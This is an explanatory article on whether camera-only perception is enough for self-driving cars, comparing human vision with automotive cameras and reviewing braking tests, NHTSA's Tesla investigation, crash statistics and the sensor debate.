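The table gives typical delays for a person in daylight, except for the braking time, which Schoettle used for an alert driver on a dry road.

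| Response to a change in light | Delay | Distance travelled at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| First impulses in the optic nerve | 30–50 ms | 0.7–1.1 m |
| First response in the visual cortex | 50–70 ms | 1.1–1.6 m |
| Pressing a button when a light appears | 200–250 ms | 4.4–5.6 m |
| Applying the brakes | 1,600 ms | 36 m |

In dim light the receptors respond more slowly, which adds several tens of milliseconds.

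A camera running at 30 frames a second can take up to 33 milliseconds to begin recording a change. Readout and a neural network typically add a few tens of milliseconds, so the car has a first result after perhaps 50 to 100 milliseconds. The eye and the camera are therefore about equally fast. A driver spends most of the 1.6 seconds after the eye responds, noticing the hazard, deciding what to do and moving a foot. A camera with no delay would save only a small part of the half-second that Schoettle allowed for an automated car.

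### What early processing can and cannot do

The limit on what software can recover from raw sensor data applies to the retina too. Information theory states it as the data processing inequality:

I(scene; processed signal) ≤ I(scene; receptor signal)

Here I is the amount of information a signal carries about the scene. If two scenes, such as a road with and without a pedestrian, produce identical signals in the receptors, no later step can distinguish them. Processing can also make a signal noisier, as subtracting one noisy reading from another did in the earlier comparison of 100 photons with 110.

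Early processing helps when the signal must then pass through a channel with limited capacity. In the low-sun example, an image processor with 256 brightness levels could lose the small difference between road and coat. If the sensor instead divided each pixel by the average of its neighbourhood and spread the 256 levels between half and twice that average, each level would be about 0.5 per cent brighter than the one below. The road and coat would then be eight or nine levels apart. The optic nerve also has limited capacity, so the retina benefits greatly from sending contrast. The benefit is much smaller for a camera that delivers 12 bits or more per pixel to a network on the same car.

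A filter that multiplies one pixel by 8 and subtracts its eight neighbours is a crude centre-surround cell, and subtracting one frame from the next reveals movement. Networks trained on photographs also commonly learn edge filters in their first layer without anyone programming them. Zheng and Meister point out that many image-recognition networks have also adopted the retina's repetition of the same small circuits across the whole visual field. A car designer therefore does not need to copy the retina to get its filters. The practical reasons for processing early are to respond sooner, move less data and adjust to the light in each part of the scene.

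### Do vision networks handle contrast as people do?

Cai and colleagues tested 45 general-purpose vision models, none of them built for driving. They gave each model pairs of images, such as a plain grey field and the same field with a faint striped patch, and measured how much the model's internal description changed. If a model matched human vision, its description would change by the same amount for any stripes that people can only just see, whether broad or fine.

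None of the models followed the human pattern for detecting faint contrast. As images got darker, all the models that Cai and colleagues report in detail lost sensitivity faster than people do. The training images may be responsible, since most were presumably well exposed and had little detail in the shadows. Training a network on dark scenes could help it detect dark coats at night.

The models did better on masking, in which one pattern makes a similar one harder to see. Two families, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, came close to the human results. Cai and colleagues suggest that the models had more opportunity to learn masking because natural photographs are full of overlapping patterns but rarely contain a barely visible pattern on a plain background.

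The models' scores for resembling human vision, however, appeared unrelated to their performance on tasks such as recognition.

In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) found that blurring a model's images made its errors more like people's. Models and people named objects in distorted images, which the people saw for a fifth of a second. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same images, blurring raised one model's score from 0.28 to 0.37. The blur that worked best roughly matched human contrast sensitivity for such brief glimpses. Some of the difference between people and machines therefore comes from fine detail that the model uses and a person at a glance does not, and there is no reason to discard that detail in a car.

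### Event cameras

An event camera comes closest to the retina's way of signaling change. Each pixel stores a brightness level and sends a signal, called an event, when the light has risen or fallen from that level by a set percentage. The event contains the pixel's position, the time and the direction of the change, which is the camera's equivalent of the retina's ON and OFF signals.

With a threshold of 15 per cent, a pixel sends about 15 events when its view moves from asphalt to white paint, because the paint is about 8 times as bright and 1.15 to the power of 15 is about 8. It sends the same number in sun and under cloud. It can respond in well under a millisecond, without waiting for the next frame.

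These advantages shrink in some driving conditions. The number of events rises when the car moves, because nearly every textured surface then moves across the sensor, and when LED lamps flicker. A vehicle ahead travelling at the same speed as the car produces few events. In the dark, photon noise causes false events. If a pixel compares two readings of about 100 photons each, then more than a quarter of the time they will differ by over 15 per cent, even under a steady light.

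For these reasons, researchers often pair event cameras with ordinary ones. In *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras* (2024), Gehrig and Scaramuzza describe a network that takes colour and detail from a camera running at 20 frames a second and uses events to update its detections between frames. The two cameras together matched the delay of a camera running at 5,000 frames a second while producing as much data as one running at 45. The method was tested on recorded driving, so its detections did not control a car.

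At 20 frames a second, a camera has 50 milliseconds between frames, in which a car at 80 km/h travels 1.1 metres. An event camera can save at most that distance, or half as much compared with a camera running at 40 frames a second. The saving matters most when something appears suddenly at close range, such as a child running out from between parked cars.

### Other sensors modelled on the retina

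In 2024, researchers at Tsinghua University presented Tianmouc, a chip with one pathway that records colour and fine detail at an ordinary frame rate and another that records differences between neighbouring pixels and between successive moments, at up to 10,000 frames a second. The retina similarly uses parallel pictures, some detailed and some fast. The chip sends 90 per cent less data. Its dynamic range of 130 dB is no better than that of many ordinary automotive sensors, so its main advantage is speed for a given amount of data.

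The Tsinghua researchers mounted the chip in a car and demonstrated it on open roads, a stage most retina-like sensors have not reached. To show that it makes driving safer, they would have to compare how soon the chip and a good automotive camera detect the same hazards.

In 2002, Wandell and colleagues described a Stanford sensor that read each pixel several times during one exposure, with memory close to the pixels. They compared these readings to the many pictures the retina makes of one scene. The sensor remained a laboratory device. The split-pixel sensors now sold for cars also combine several readings, but their designers did not need the retina as a model.

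Researchers at Penn State University have developed a sensor that imitates how rods and cones adapt to changing light. T3's *This self-driving breakthrough could make night vision next-level* reports "more than 95% visual accuracy" across different lighting conditions in early tests, but mentions no road trial. An ordinary camera can already change its exposure between frames, so the new sensor would have to do better in scenes where one exposure does not suit the whole view, such as at a tunnel exit or beside an oncoming headlamp.

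## What tests and crash records show

Track tests and crash records measure whether a car stops, which depends on its software, brakes and headlamps as well as its camera. A car can therefore hit someone even if its camera has a wide dynamic range and high resolution. Much of the evidence about pedestrians comes from automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when the driver does not. Many ordinary cars have it, so researchers can compare similar cars with and without it.

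### Automatic braking by day and in the dark

Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by US insurers, studied nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes involving cars from the 2017 to 2020 model years. She compared cars of the same model with and without pedestrian braking. Cars that had it were involved in pedestrian crashes 27 per cent less often, according to *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022).

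Nobody records how far each car travels in the dark, so separate crash rates for day and night are hard to calculate. Cicchino's second method in *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* avoids this problem by comparing pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that automatic emergency braking cannot affect. If cars without the system have 100 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 crashes of the other type, and cars with it have 68, the system has reduced the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32 per cent, however far either group drove.

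For nearly 650 of the crashes, Cicchino had details of the lighting, the speed limit and what the car was doing.

| Conditions | Odds of a pedestrian crash with AEB |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% lower |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial lighting | 33% lower |
| Night, no lighting | No difference |
| Speed limit up to 25 mph (40 km/h) | 32% lower |
| Speed limit of 30–35 mph (48–56 km/h) | 34% lower |
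| Speed limit of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more | No reduction |
| Car turning | No reduction |

More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022), so pedestrian AEB made no measurable difference where many of the deaths occur. Speed may also be a reason, because unlit roads often have high speed limits and a car that reacts in half a second needs 43 metres to stop from 80 km/h. The results combine cars with different sensors, so they cannot show whether cameras were at fault.

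### Which cars used cameras alone

IIHS also tested eight small SUVs in full darkness on a covered track, using high beams and then low beams. Only two relied on cameras alone.

| Sensors | Cars | Result in the dark |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | Subaru Forester, Chevrolet Trailblazer | Similar to the three cars in the next row |
| Camera and radar | Honda CR-V, Volvo XC40, Hyundai Venue | Similar to the camera-only cars |
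| Camera and radar | Toyota C-HR, Ford Bronco Sport | Best of the eight |
| Radar only | Volkswagen Taos | Same as by day, when it was the worst of the eight |

Apart from the Taos, the cars generally did worse in the dark than by day, especially on low beams. Neither radar, which does not need light, nor better headlamps guaranteed a good result. The C-HR outperformed every other car on low beams even when fitted with headlamps that IIHS rated poor. With only eight cars, each from a different manufacturer, the test cannot separate the effect of radar from that of the software.

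Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road at night. The Subaru Forester, whose braking system used two forward-facing cameras and no forward radar, hit the dummy in 2 per cent of trials. The Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5, which combined a camera with radar, hit it in 84 per cent and 88 per cent of trials respectively.

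Kidd and Spivey varied the dummy's clothing and the light on the crossing. The table gives the average speed reduction for the two cars that performed poorly, using figures from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A reduction of 100 per cent means the car stopped in time.

| Clothing and headlamps | Added light | CR-V | CX-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
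| Black, high beams | None | 40% | 68% |
| Black, low beams | None | 0% | 30% |
| Black, low beams | 20 lux | 39% | 84% |
| White, low beams | None | 0% | 38% |
| White, low beams | 10 lux | 95% | 33% |
| White, low beams | 20 lux | 62% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket, low beams | None | 0% | 53% |
| Reflective strips, low beams | None, 10 or 20 lux | 0% | 0% |

A shortage of light cannot explain most of these failures. A car that reacts in half a second can stop from 40 km/h in 13 metres. At that distance, under the low beams assumed earlier, a black coat has a luminance of about 0.35 cd/m² and a white one nearly 6 cd/m², both above the 0.1 cd/m² used in the photon budget. Reflective strips are brighter still, and when worn on the limbs they help human drivers recognise someone walking, but neither car slowed for them.

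Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be inadequate or the detection software too brittle. The results with bright clothing point mainly to the software, although strips bright enough to saturate the pixels would also be a camera problem.

The Forester's result is good evidence that cameras alone can detect a pedestrian in the dark at town speeds. It does not show that the car would stop from 80 km/h, or with an oncoming headlamp beside the pedestrian.

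### Repeating the same test

One successful run does not show that a car will succeed every time. The Forester hit the dummy in only one trial, when the dummy wore reflective strips and the crossing had 10 lux of added light, and it slowed by more than 80 per cent before the impact. It stopped every time in the other conditions, including the one with strips and no added light.

Mary Cummings and Benjamin Bauchwitz, then at Duke University, ran repeated highway and track tests on three Tesla Model 3s. They found that the driver-assistance alerts varied considerably, both between the cars and between runs of the same car. The cars had radar as well as cameras, so the results describe the complete system and don't show how much of the variation came from its computer vision.

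Testers need many runs to find occasional failures. If a car fails one run in 20, a tester who makes five runs has a 77 per cent chance of seeing no failure. Even after 60 runs, the chance is about 5 per cent.

### The US braking rule

Twenty carmakers have met a voluntary commitment to fit AEB to nearly all new US vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The performance requirement is low, since a system can qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph (16 km/h) in a single test with another vehicle as the target.

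A much stricter federal rule, issued in 2024, requires automatic emergency braking systems that can prevent collisions with other vehicles at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Carmakers were supposed to comply by September 2029, but in November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving them until September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

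In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, as saying "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the deployment of autonomous vehicles, which also use automatic braking.

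The rule requires systems to intervene for pedestrians at speeds of up to 45 mph (72 km/h). A car that reacts in half a second needs about 36 metres to stop from that speed on a dry road. Under the low beams assumed earlier, a dark coat at that distance has a luminance of 0.05 cd/m², half the value used in the photon budget. High beams would make it 15 times brighter. The rule sets a level of performance and leaves the choice of sensors to the carmaker, so better headlamps are one way to meet it with cameras alone.

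Some current vehicles do badly in less demanding tests. IIHS (2026) rated cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups in October, and many received marginal or poor, its two lowest ratings. Two electric delivery vans, the Chevrolet BrightDrop 400 and the Rivian RCV-Delivery 500, earned the highest rating for avoiding pedestrians.

### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software detects when its cameras' view is degraded and warns the driver in time. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

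Tesla introduced software to detect poor visibility when it began phasing out radar in 2021. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and NHTSA found that FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

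The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla also told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so the agency believes there may have been more.

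Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles would require the distance the cars drove on FSD in poor visibility, and comparing that rate with human driving would require the crash rate of people in the same conditions. The case also provides little evidence about ordinary rain or darkness, because NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility leaves out conditions that a car can overcome with wipers or headlamps.

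A human driver was supervising the software in each of the nine cars. Some drivers may not have known that the cameras were performing poorly or that they had to take over, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Glare or dust may also have made it hard for the drivers to see.

NHTSA's information request, a letter dated July 2, 2026, contains 24 demands. The agency asks how far away Tesla's system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks which crashed cars had "direct photon-counting", and whether it would have helped them. It asks about a 2024 change that turned a warning of degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA also quotes Musk's public statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and asks whether this matches the system's capabilities.

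### "Radar Saves Us"

NHTSA is also demanding the emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", and an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that the agency is demanding the document itself, but NHTSA's letter shows that Tesla had already handed it over.

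NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. The title suggests that it describes situations where radar helped, but the letter does not describe the document's contents. It could report systematic tests or a handful of incidents, and only systematic tests would show how much safety the cars lost without radar.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". The request for detection distances in fog and glare kept its August deadline. By early December, NHTSA had not announced a decision in the case.

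The public may see only part of the evidence. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold marked material about eight crash reports. Hill and Parkinson (2026) report in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions in other federal records also limit what outsiders can learn about fatal crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems.

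### Crash rates of driverless services

Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the areas where it operates. IIHS also reports that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers.

Serious crashes are rare, so estimates of their rate can be uncertain even after many miles. Waymo's peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million driverless miles, published in 2025, found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 39 to 99 per cent. At that benchmark of roughly 0.2 serious crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had only about a dozen over the same distance.

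Deaths are rarer still, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles driven in America. A fleet with that death rate would average three deaths in 250 million miles and have a 5 per cent chance of having none. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to provide strong evidence that it was safer than average.

Tesla's robotaxi fleet is much too small to cover 250 million miles soon. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates it at 1,000 vehicles, which would need almost seven years if each drove 100 miles a day. Even serious-injury crashes would be too rare at first to show much about the fleet's safety. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about two in 10 million miles, with a 14 per cent chance of having none.

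Tesla's statistics for FSD in customers' cars cannot show how safely the software drives on its own, because a human supervises it and can prevent many of its mistakes from becoming crashes. The statistics may also omit some of the worst crashes. The Office of Senator Markey points out that a car may send Tesla no data if a crash is severe enough to destroy its communication equipment.

Even precise crash rates for Waymo and Tesla would not isolate the effect of their sensors. Waymo maps its streets in advance and can suspend service in bad weather. The companies also use different software, drive in different areas and have different amounts of experience. Tesla put human safety monitors in its early robotaxis. Its fleet is also still changing, and according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the company plans to add Cybercabs and locations gradually.

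It can be hard to tell whether a driving error came from a failure of vision. A petitioner sent NHTSA three videos as evidence that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit near schools. The cars might have failed to detect a sign, used an outdated map, or read the sign correctly but failed to slow down. Only the first would be a failure of vision, and even then the software could have failed to recognize a sign that the camera captured clearly.

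If a camera-only service drove hundreds of millions of miles with few serious crashes, cameras would clearly be enough for the places and weather in which it operated. A high crash rate would be less informative, because it could have many causes besides the cameras.

### How often human drivers crash because they did not see

The best-known US data on why people crash come from a federal survey of more than 5,000 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators identified the last failure in the chain of events leading to each crash and assigned it to a driver in 94 per cent of cases.

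| Last failure by the driver | Share |
|---|---|
| Recognition, such as inattention, distraction or not looking properly | 41% |
| Decision, such as driving too fast or misjudging a gap | 33% |
| Performance, such as overcorrecting | 11% |
| Falling asleep or being physically unable to drive | 7% |
| Other | 8% |

Recognition errors are the largest group, but many of them happen because the driver is looking elsewhere or thinking about something else, which sharper eyesight would not prevent. Investigators blamed glare in fewer than one crash in 200. But the survey covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight, and it names a single final failure for each crash, which can hide the contribution of darkness or alcohol.

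IIHS researchers reanalysed these crashes in 2020. They attributed 24 per cent to failures of sensing and perceiving alone, including distraction, blocked views and hazards recognised too late. They attributed a further 10 per cent to the driver being incapacitated, for example by alcohol or sleep. By this estimate, a machine that was always alert and perceived hazards well, but otherwise drove like a person, would prevent about a third of crashes.

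Fatal crashes have a different mix of causes. In 2023, about 30 per cent of US road deaths happened in crashes involving a drunk driver and 29 per cent in crashes involving speeding, with some overlap. Police attributed only about 8 per cent to distraction. That figure is probably too low, since IIHS reports that police undercount phone use before crashes.

A robotaxi that sees no better than a person could therefore have far fewer crashes, just by avoiding those caused by drinking, phone use and speeding.

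### Taking a sensor away

Researchers can measure what lidar or radar contributes by training and testing versions of the same system with and without it. A team at MIT did this in 2022 with BEVFusion, a network that combines camera and lidar data. One task was to label the road, crossings and lane lines around a car, using recordings from Boston and Singapore. At night, the camera-only version scored 30.8 out of 100 for how closely its labels matched the true layout. Adding lidar raised the score to 43.6, a larger gain than during the day.

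Cameras also made up for lidar's weakness in rain. The system that combined the two scored 69.9 out of 100 at detecting objects in rain, compared with 59.2 for an earlier network that used lidar alone.

These results probably exaggerate what a current car would lose without lidar. The cameras had 1.4 megapixels, with about 23 pixels per degree at the front, and their images were compressed, which may have removed detail in dark areas. Camera-only networks have also improved since 2022. The scores measure how well a network describes the scene, and a car can brake in time for a pedestrian even if its network misplaces the edge of a crossing.

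Tesla's removal of radar in 2021 could provide evidence closer to real driving, since similar Teslas were on the road with and without radar. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any tests in poor visibility that it ran before or after the change, and for comparisons between versions of the system. Such tests would isolate the effect of radar only if Tesla ran both configurations in the same fog and glare with software of the same generation.

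## The argument from human driving, premise by premise

Musk's argument from human driving is short because it leaves several steps unstated. In full, it has four premises:

1. People drive acceptably well by sight.
2. Cameras deliver at least the visual information that eyes do.
3. A computer can use that information as well as a brain can.
4. Driving as well as people do is good enough.

Cameras are enough if all four premises are true. If any of them is false, cameras might still be enough, but human driving would no longer be a reason to think so.

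Critics dispute different premises of the argument. Krafcik used his estimate of Tesla's eyesight to dispute the claim that its cameras match the eye. Missy Cummings, the engineer whose tests of three Teslas found inconsistent alerts, doubts the software as well as the cameras. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, argues that matching people is too low a goal.

### Hearing, balance and touch

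Drivers can hear a siren before they see the ambulance, and they can feel a skid through the seat. These senses help, but there is little evidence that driving depends on them. Deaf people hold ordinary driving licences in the United States and much of Europe. People can also drive without feeling the car move. In 2024 the German company Vay began delivering rental cars in Las Vegas using remote drivers who watch the road on video screens. Hearing and balance probably matter most in rare situations, such as when a siren is behind a building or there is ice on the road, and ordinary driving provides little evidence about those situations.

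A car can carry substitutes for these senses anyway. Electronic stability control, which nearly all new cars have, measures the car's rotation, sideways acceleration and wheel speeds, and brakes individual wheels when a skid begins. Waymo's microphones detect and locate sirens, according to Contrary Research's *Tesla, Waymo, and the Great Sensor Debate* (2025). A car with motion sensors and microphones but no lidar or radar still counts as camera-only.

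People also slow down or stop when they cannot see. Miller notes that drivers usually do this in strong glare and that camera-only cars should do the same, while a car with lidar can keep its speed. But a car can only slow down for poor visibility if its software detects it. Human drivers rarely fail to notice fog, though they often drive too fast in it. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect the poor visibility or warned the driver just before impact.

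### Whether cameras deliver what eyes do

The earlier comparisons give a different answer for each quantity:

- **Dynamic range:** a good automotive camera probably captures at least as much in one image as a driver sees at one moment, but a large, bright light can erase its lead.
- **Low light:** an eye and a camera count similar numbers of photons from a dark coat, and estimates for the eye vary too much to say which does better.
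- **Sharpness:** a narrow camera can beat 20/20 vision, but a wide one is much less sharp than an eye looking straight at something.
- **Field of view:** a ring of cameras covers every direction at once, but it cannot lean forward to see past a hedge.
- **Depth:** two cameras 30 centimetres apart measure distance more finely than two eyes.
- **Delay:** the eye and the camera are about equally fast.

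Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said in a talk that Finviz quotes that "the cameras have enough information already" and that extracting it is an AI problem.

A camera that is worse than the eye on one measure may still be good enough, because driving may not need all of the eye's ability, or the car may compensate. For example, if a car reacts faster than a human driver, it can detect a pedestrian later and still stop in the same place.

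Matching the eye on every quantity would not prove that a car's cameras are good enough either, because the best figures may come from different cameras. If the sharp camera points straight ahead and a motorcycle approaches from the side, only a less sharp, wide camera records the motorcycle. Engineers also tend to measure one quantity at a time, while a driver may face a pedestrian in a dark coat, an oncoming headlamp and a wet windscreen at once.

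A more direct test would have skilled drivers drive a closed course using only the car's camera images, shown on screens, and then again looking through the windscreen. If they drove equally well both ways, the images would contain enough information for a human brain on that course. If they drove worse with the camera images, the cause could be either the cameras or the screens, which cannot reproduce the full brightness of a headlamp.

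### Whether a computer can do the brain's part

Human driving shows what eyes and a brain can do together, but it is not evidence that a less capable computer could drive with the same images.

The usual reply is that computers are catching up. According to Contrary Research, Tesla replaced its separate perception and planning programs in March 2024 with a single "end-to-end" network that turns video directly into driving commands. The change removed most of the roughly 300,000 lines of hand-written control code. Wayve and Waabi are also developing end-to-end systems.

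Waymo has moved from many specialised networks to a few large ones, but it doesn't rely on a single network. Waymo's software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard. A separate program checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo also uses a vision-language model, which combines image recognition with general knowledge, to interpret unusual scenes such as a police officer directing traffic. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), such models judge space poorly on their own and are too slow to control the car, so a faster system does the driving.

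Programs that learn to drive by copying people are known to struggle in situations those people rarely encountered. In an argument described by Contrary Research, the journalist Timothy Lee cites a 2011 experiment with a racing game. The human player mostly stayed near the centre of the track, so the program that copied him never learned what to do near the edge. Small errors took it into unfamiliar positions, where it made larger ones.

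Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second on a ten-minute drive, or 6,000 in all, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a slip each time. If it recovers immediately, it will make an average of 0.06 bad decisions per drive. If it never recovers, every decision after the slip is bad too, and the average is about

0.00001 × 6,000² / 2 = 180 bad decisions, or 18 seconds

Developers can use simulation to teach a driving network to recover from its own mistakes. Waymo uses simulated traffic that reacts to the car, so the network's mistakes affect what happens next and it can learn to correct them.

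Cummings, who now directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center, thinks people underestimate how unpredictable neural networks are. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she describes driving several recent cars towards an inflatable dummy at 40 mph (64 km/h) a couple of hundred times. One driver-assistance system could not reliably detect the dummy. She does not name the system or its sensors, so the result is not specific evidence against cameras.

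She also says neural networks are "nondeterministic by design", giving the example of a chatbot that answers the same question differently each time. Chatbots do this because their developers add random choice. A driving network can work without it, but its behaviour can still vary because two drives on the same road never produce identical images.

Waymo's more than 200 million driverless miles show that computers can drive well with cameras, lidar and radar. There is much less evidence for cameras alone. Tesla's camera-only cars had covered 380,000 driverless miles by the summer of 2026, according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). Those miles show that a camera-only car can drive itself in parts of Texas, but they are too few to show whether it does so as safely as a person, since human drivers would average fewer than 0.1 serious-injury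 crashes over that distance.

### Dolgov's objection: matching people is too little

In a 2026 talk at Y Combinator's Startup School, Dolgov accepted human driving as a "proof of existence". He said relying on cameras would be "a very reasonable way to go" if the goal were roughly human performance or a product that assists a driver. But for a driverless car that is far safer than people, "weak sensing just leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early", as CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) quotes him. Electrek takes this as an admission that cameras can match a human, but Dolgov only called them a reasonable choice for that goal.

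He also said that each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, takes about ten times as much effort as the one before. A developer who extrapolates from quick early progress may therefore choose a technology that stalls before it is safe enough.

For example, suppose a new system has 100 crashes per 100 million miles because of software errors. If it uses only cameras, it has another 5 because the cameras fail to register a hazard. A system with lidar and radar has only 0.5 crashes of that kind. The developers then improve the software.

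| Software errors | Crashes, cameras only | Crashes, with lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 105 | 100.5 |
| Cut by a factor of 10 | 15 | 10.5 |
| Cut by a factor of 100 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Cut by a factor of 1,000 | 5.1 | 0.6 |

At the start, the two systems are almost equally safe, so a demonstration would show little difference. If human drivers had 20 crashes over the same distance, both systems would have fewer crashes than they do after the first improvement. But if the target were 2 crashes, the camera-only system would never reach it.

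The dispute therefore depends on how many crashes remain because the cameras missed something. Electrek and CleanTechnica report examples from Dolgov's talk, but no measurements that would answer this. In a dust storm in Phoenix, the camera recorded almost nothing while lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside. In another example, a tree branch stuck to a Waymo and its wipers could not remove it, but the car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot.

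A camera-only developer could answer some of these examples. The car could pull over in a dust storm, as a careful driver would. Overlapping cameras in different places would help with a covered lens, because one leaf rarely covers both, although Electrek calls this a failure that camera-only cars cannot engineer their way around. Near-infrared lamps or a thermal camera might have revealed the children Dolgov showed chasing dogs across an unlit street.

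A car with human-level sight could also drive better than a human, since it would not be impaired by alcohol or distracted by a phone. That does not help in the dust storm, where even a sober, attentive driver could not see the pedestrian.

### A driver with perfect eyes in fog

Imagine a driver whose eyes register every photon that enters them, with no noise or scatter, on a motorway in dense daytime fog. By a traditional definition, visibility is the distance at which the contrast of a black object against the fog falls to 2 per cent. If visibility is 50 metres, then

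contrast = 0.02^(distance / 50)

By Rose and Weimer's rule, a viewer needs 25 / contrast² photons to detect the object. The table assumes a black coat the same size as the one in the earlier photon budget, fog with a luminance of 1,000 cd/m², a 3-millimetre pupil and light collected over a tenth of a second.

| Distance | Contrast | Photons needed | Photons arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 2% | 62,500 | 350 million |
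| 100 m | 0.04% | 160 million | 87 million |
| 150 m | 0.0008% | 390 billion | 39 million |

Even a driver with perfect eyes could not see the coat until it was just under 100 metres away, but could still drive safely by slowing down. Given Schoettle's figures for wet-road friction and reaction time, a car travelling at about 70 km/h can stop within that distance. Ordinary eyes can see the coat from about half as far away, which lowers the safe speed to about 44 km/h.

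Radar passes through fog far more easily than visible light does. If it kept the 250-metre range that Schoettle gave it, an automated car could stop from 145 km/h on the same wet road, provided its software could distinguish a stopped lorry from a metal barrier. Lidar would help less because fog scatters its light too.

In this fog, sight is enough for careful driving, but radar still lets the car detect things that no eye or camera could. Slowing down can also be dangerous, because the driver behind may not slow down too.

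### Three separate claims about cameras

The debate often runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- Cameras can suffice, meaning that some camera-only car could drive as safely as people.
- These cameras suffice, meaning that the cameras on a particular car are good enough.
- Extra sensors add nothing to a car that already has good cameras.

Cameras could match human safety and several kinds of sensor could still be essential, if the required standard is higher than human driving. Contrary Research treats these as alternatives, only one of which can be true.

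Human driving supports only the claim that cameras *can* be enough. Krafcik's remarks about 20/60 vision concern one car's cameras, so his remarks could be right even if better cameras would be enough. The Phoenix dust storm is evidence that extra sensors add something, but one example cannot show how often they prevent a crash.

On a slide in *Are we there yet?*, an undated presentation, Cummings calls vision-only self-driving "a non-starter" and lists highway driving among the challenges. She gives no reasons on the slide. Tesla's driverless cars in Texas count against her claim if she means that such cars cannot operate at all, but not if she means that they cannot operate safely on a large scale.

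### Cost and fleet data

Tesla's case for leaving out lidar also rests on price. Contrary Research reports a 2024 estimate of $12,700 for the sensors on Waymo's fifth-generation car, compared with $400 for Tesla's. The difference is about 4 cents a mile over 300,000 miles of robotaxi service, but it would add about 40 per cent to the price of a private buyer's $29,990 Cybercab.

Prices are falling, however. A lidar unit cost about $75,000 in the early 2010s. According to Gasgoo's *Is LiDAR No Longer Necessary in the Automotive Sector?*, the main lidar for a Chinese driver-assistance system cost about $200 in 2025, down from $500 two years earlier. Some cars priced at around 80,000 yuan (roughly $11,000) now have one. Robotaxis need more and better units than these cars. Dolgov said that each of Waymo's six hardware generations had cut the cost drastically, and warned against relying on "a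 number that has a fairly short shelf life".

Cost can also affect safety. If all cars would otherwise crash equally often, a cheap system that prevents half the crashes of a million cars saves more people than an expensive one that prevents 90 per cent of the crashes of 100,000. This is a good reason to accept somewhat weaker sensing, but it assumes the cheap system does prevent half the crashes.

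The other argument is that cheap cars provide more training data. Tesla's customers drive an estimated 50 billion miles a year, while Waymo had covered 71 million miles with passengers and no driver by March 2025. Lee doubts that this advantage is decisive. Waymo's recordings include measured distances, and Tesla's records of drivers taking over are hard to interpret because people also take over for ordinary reasons, such as stopping for a rest.

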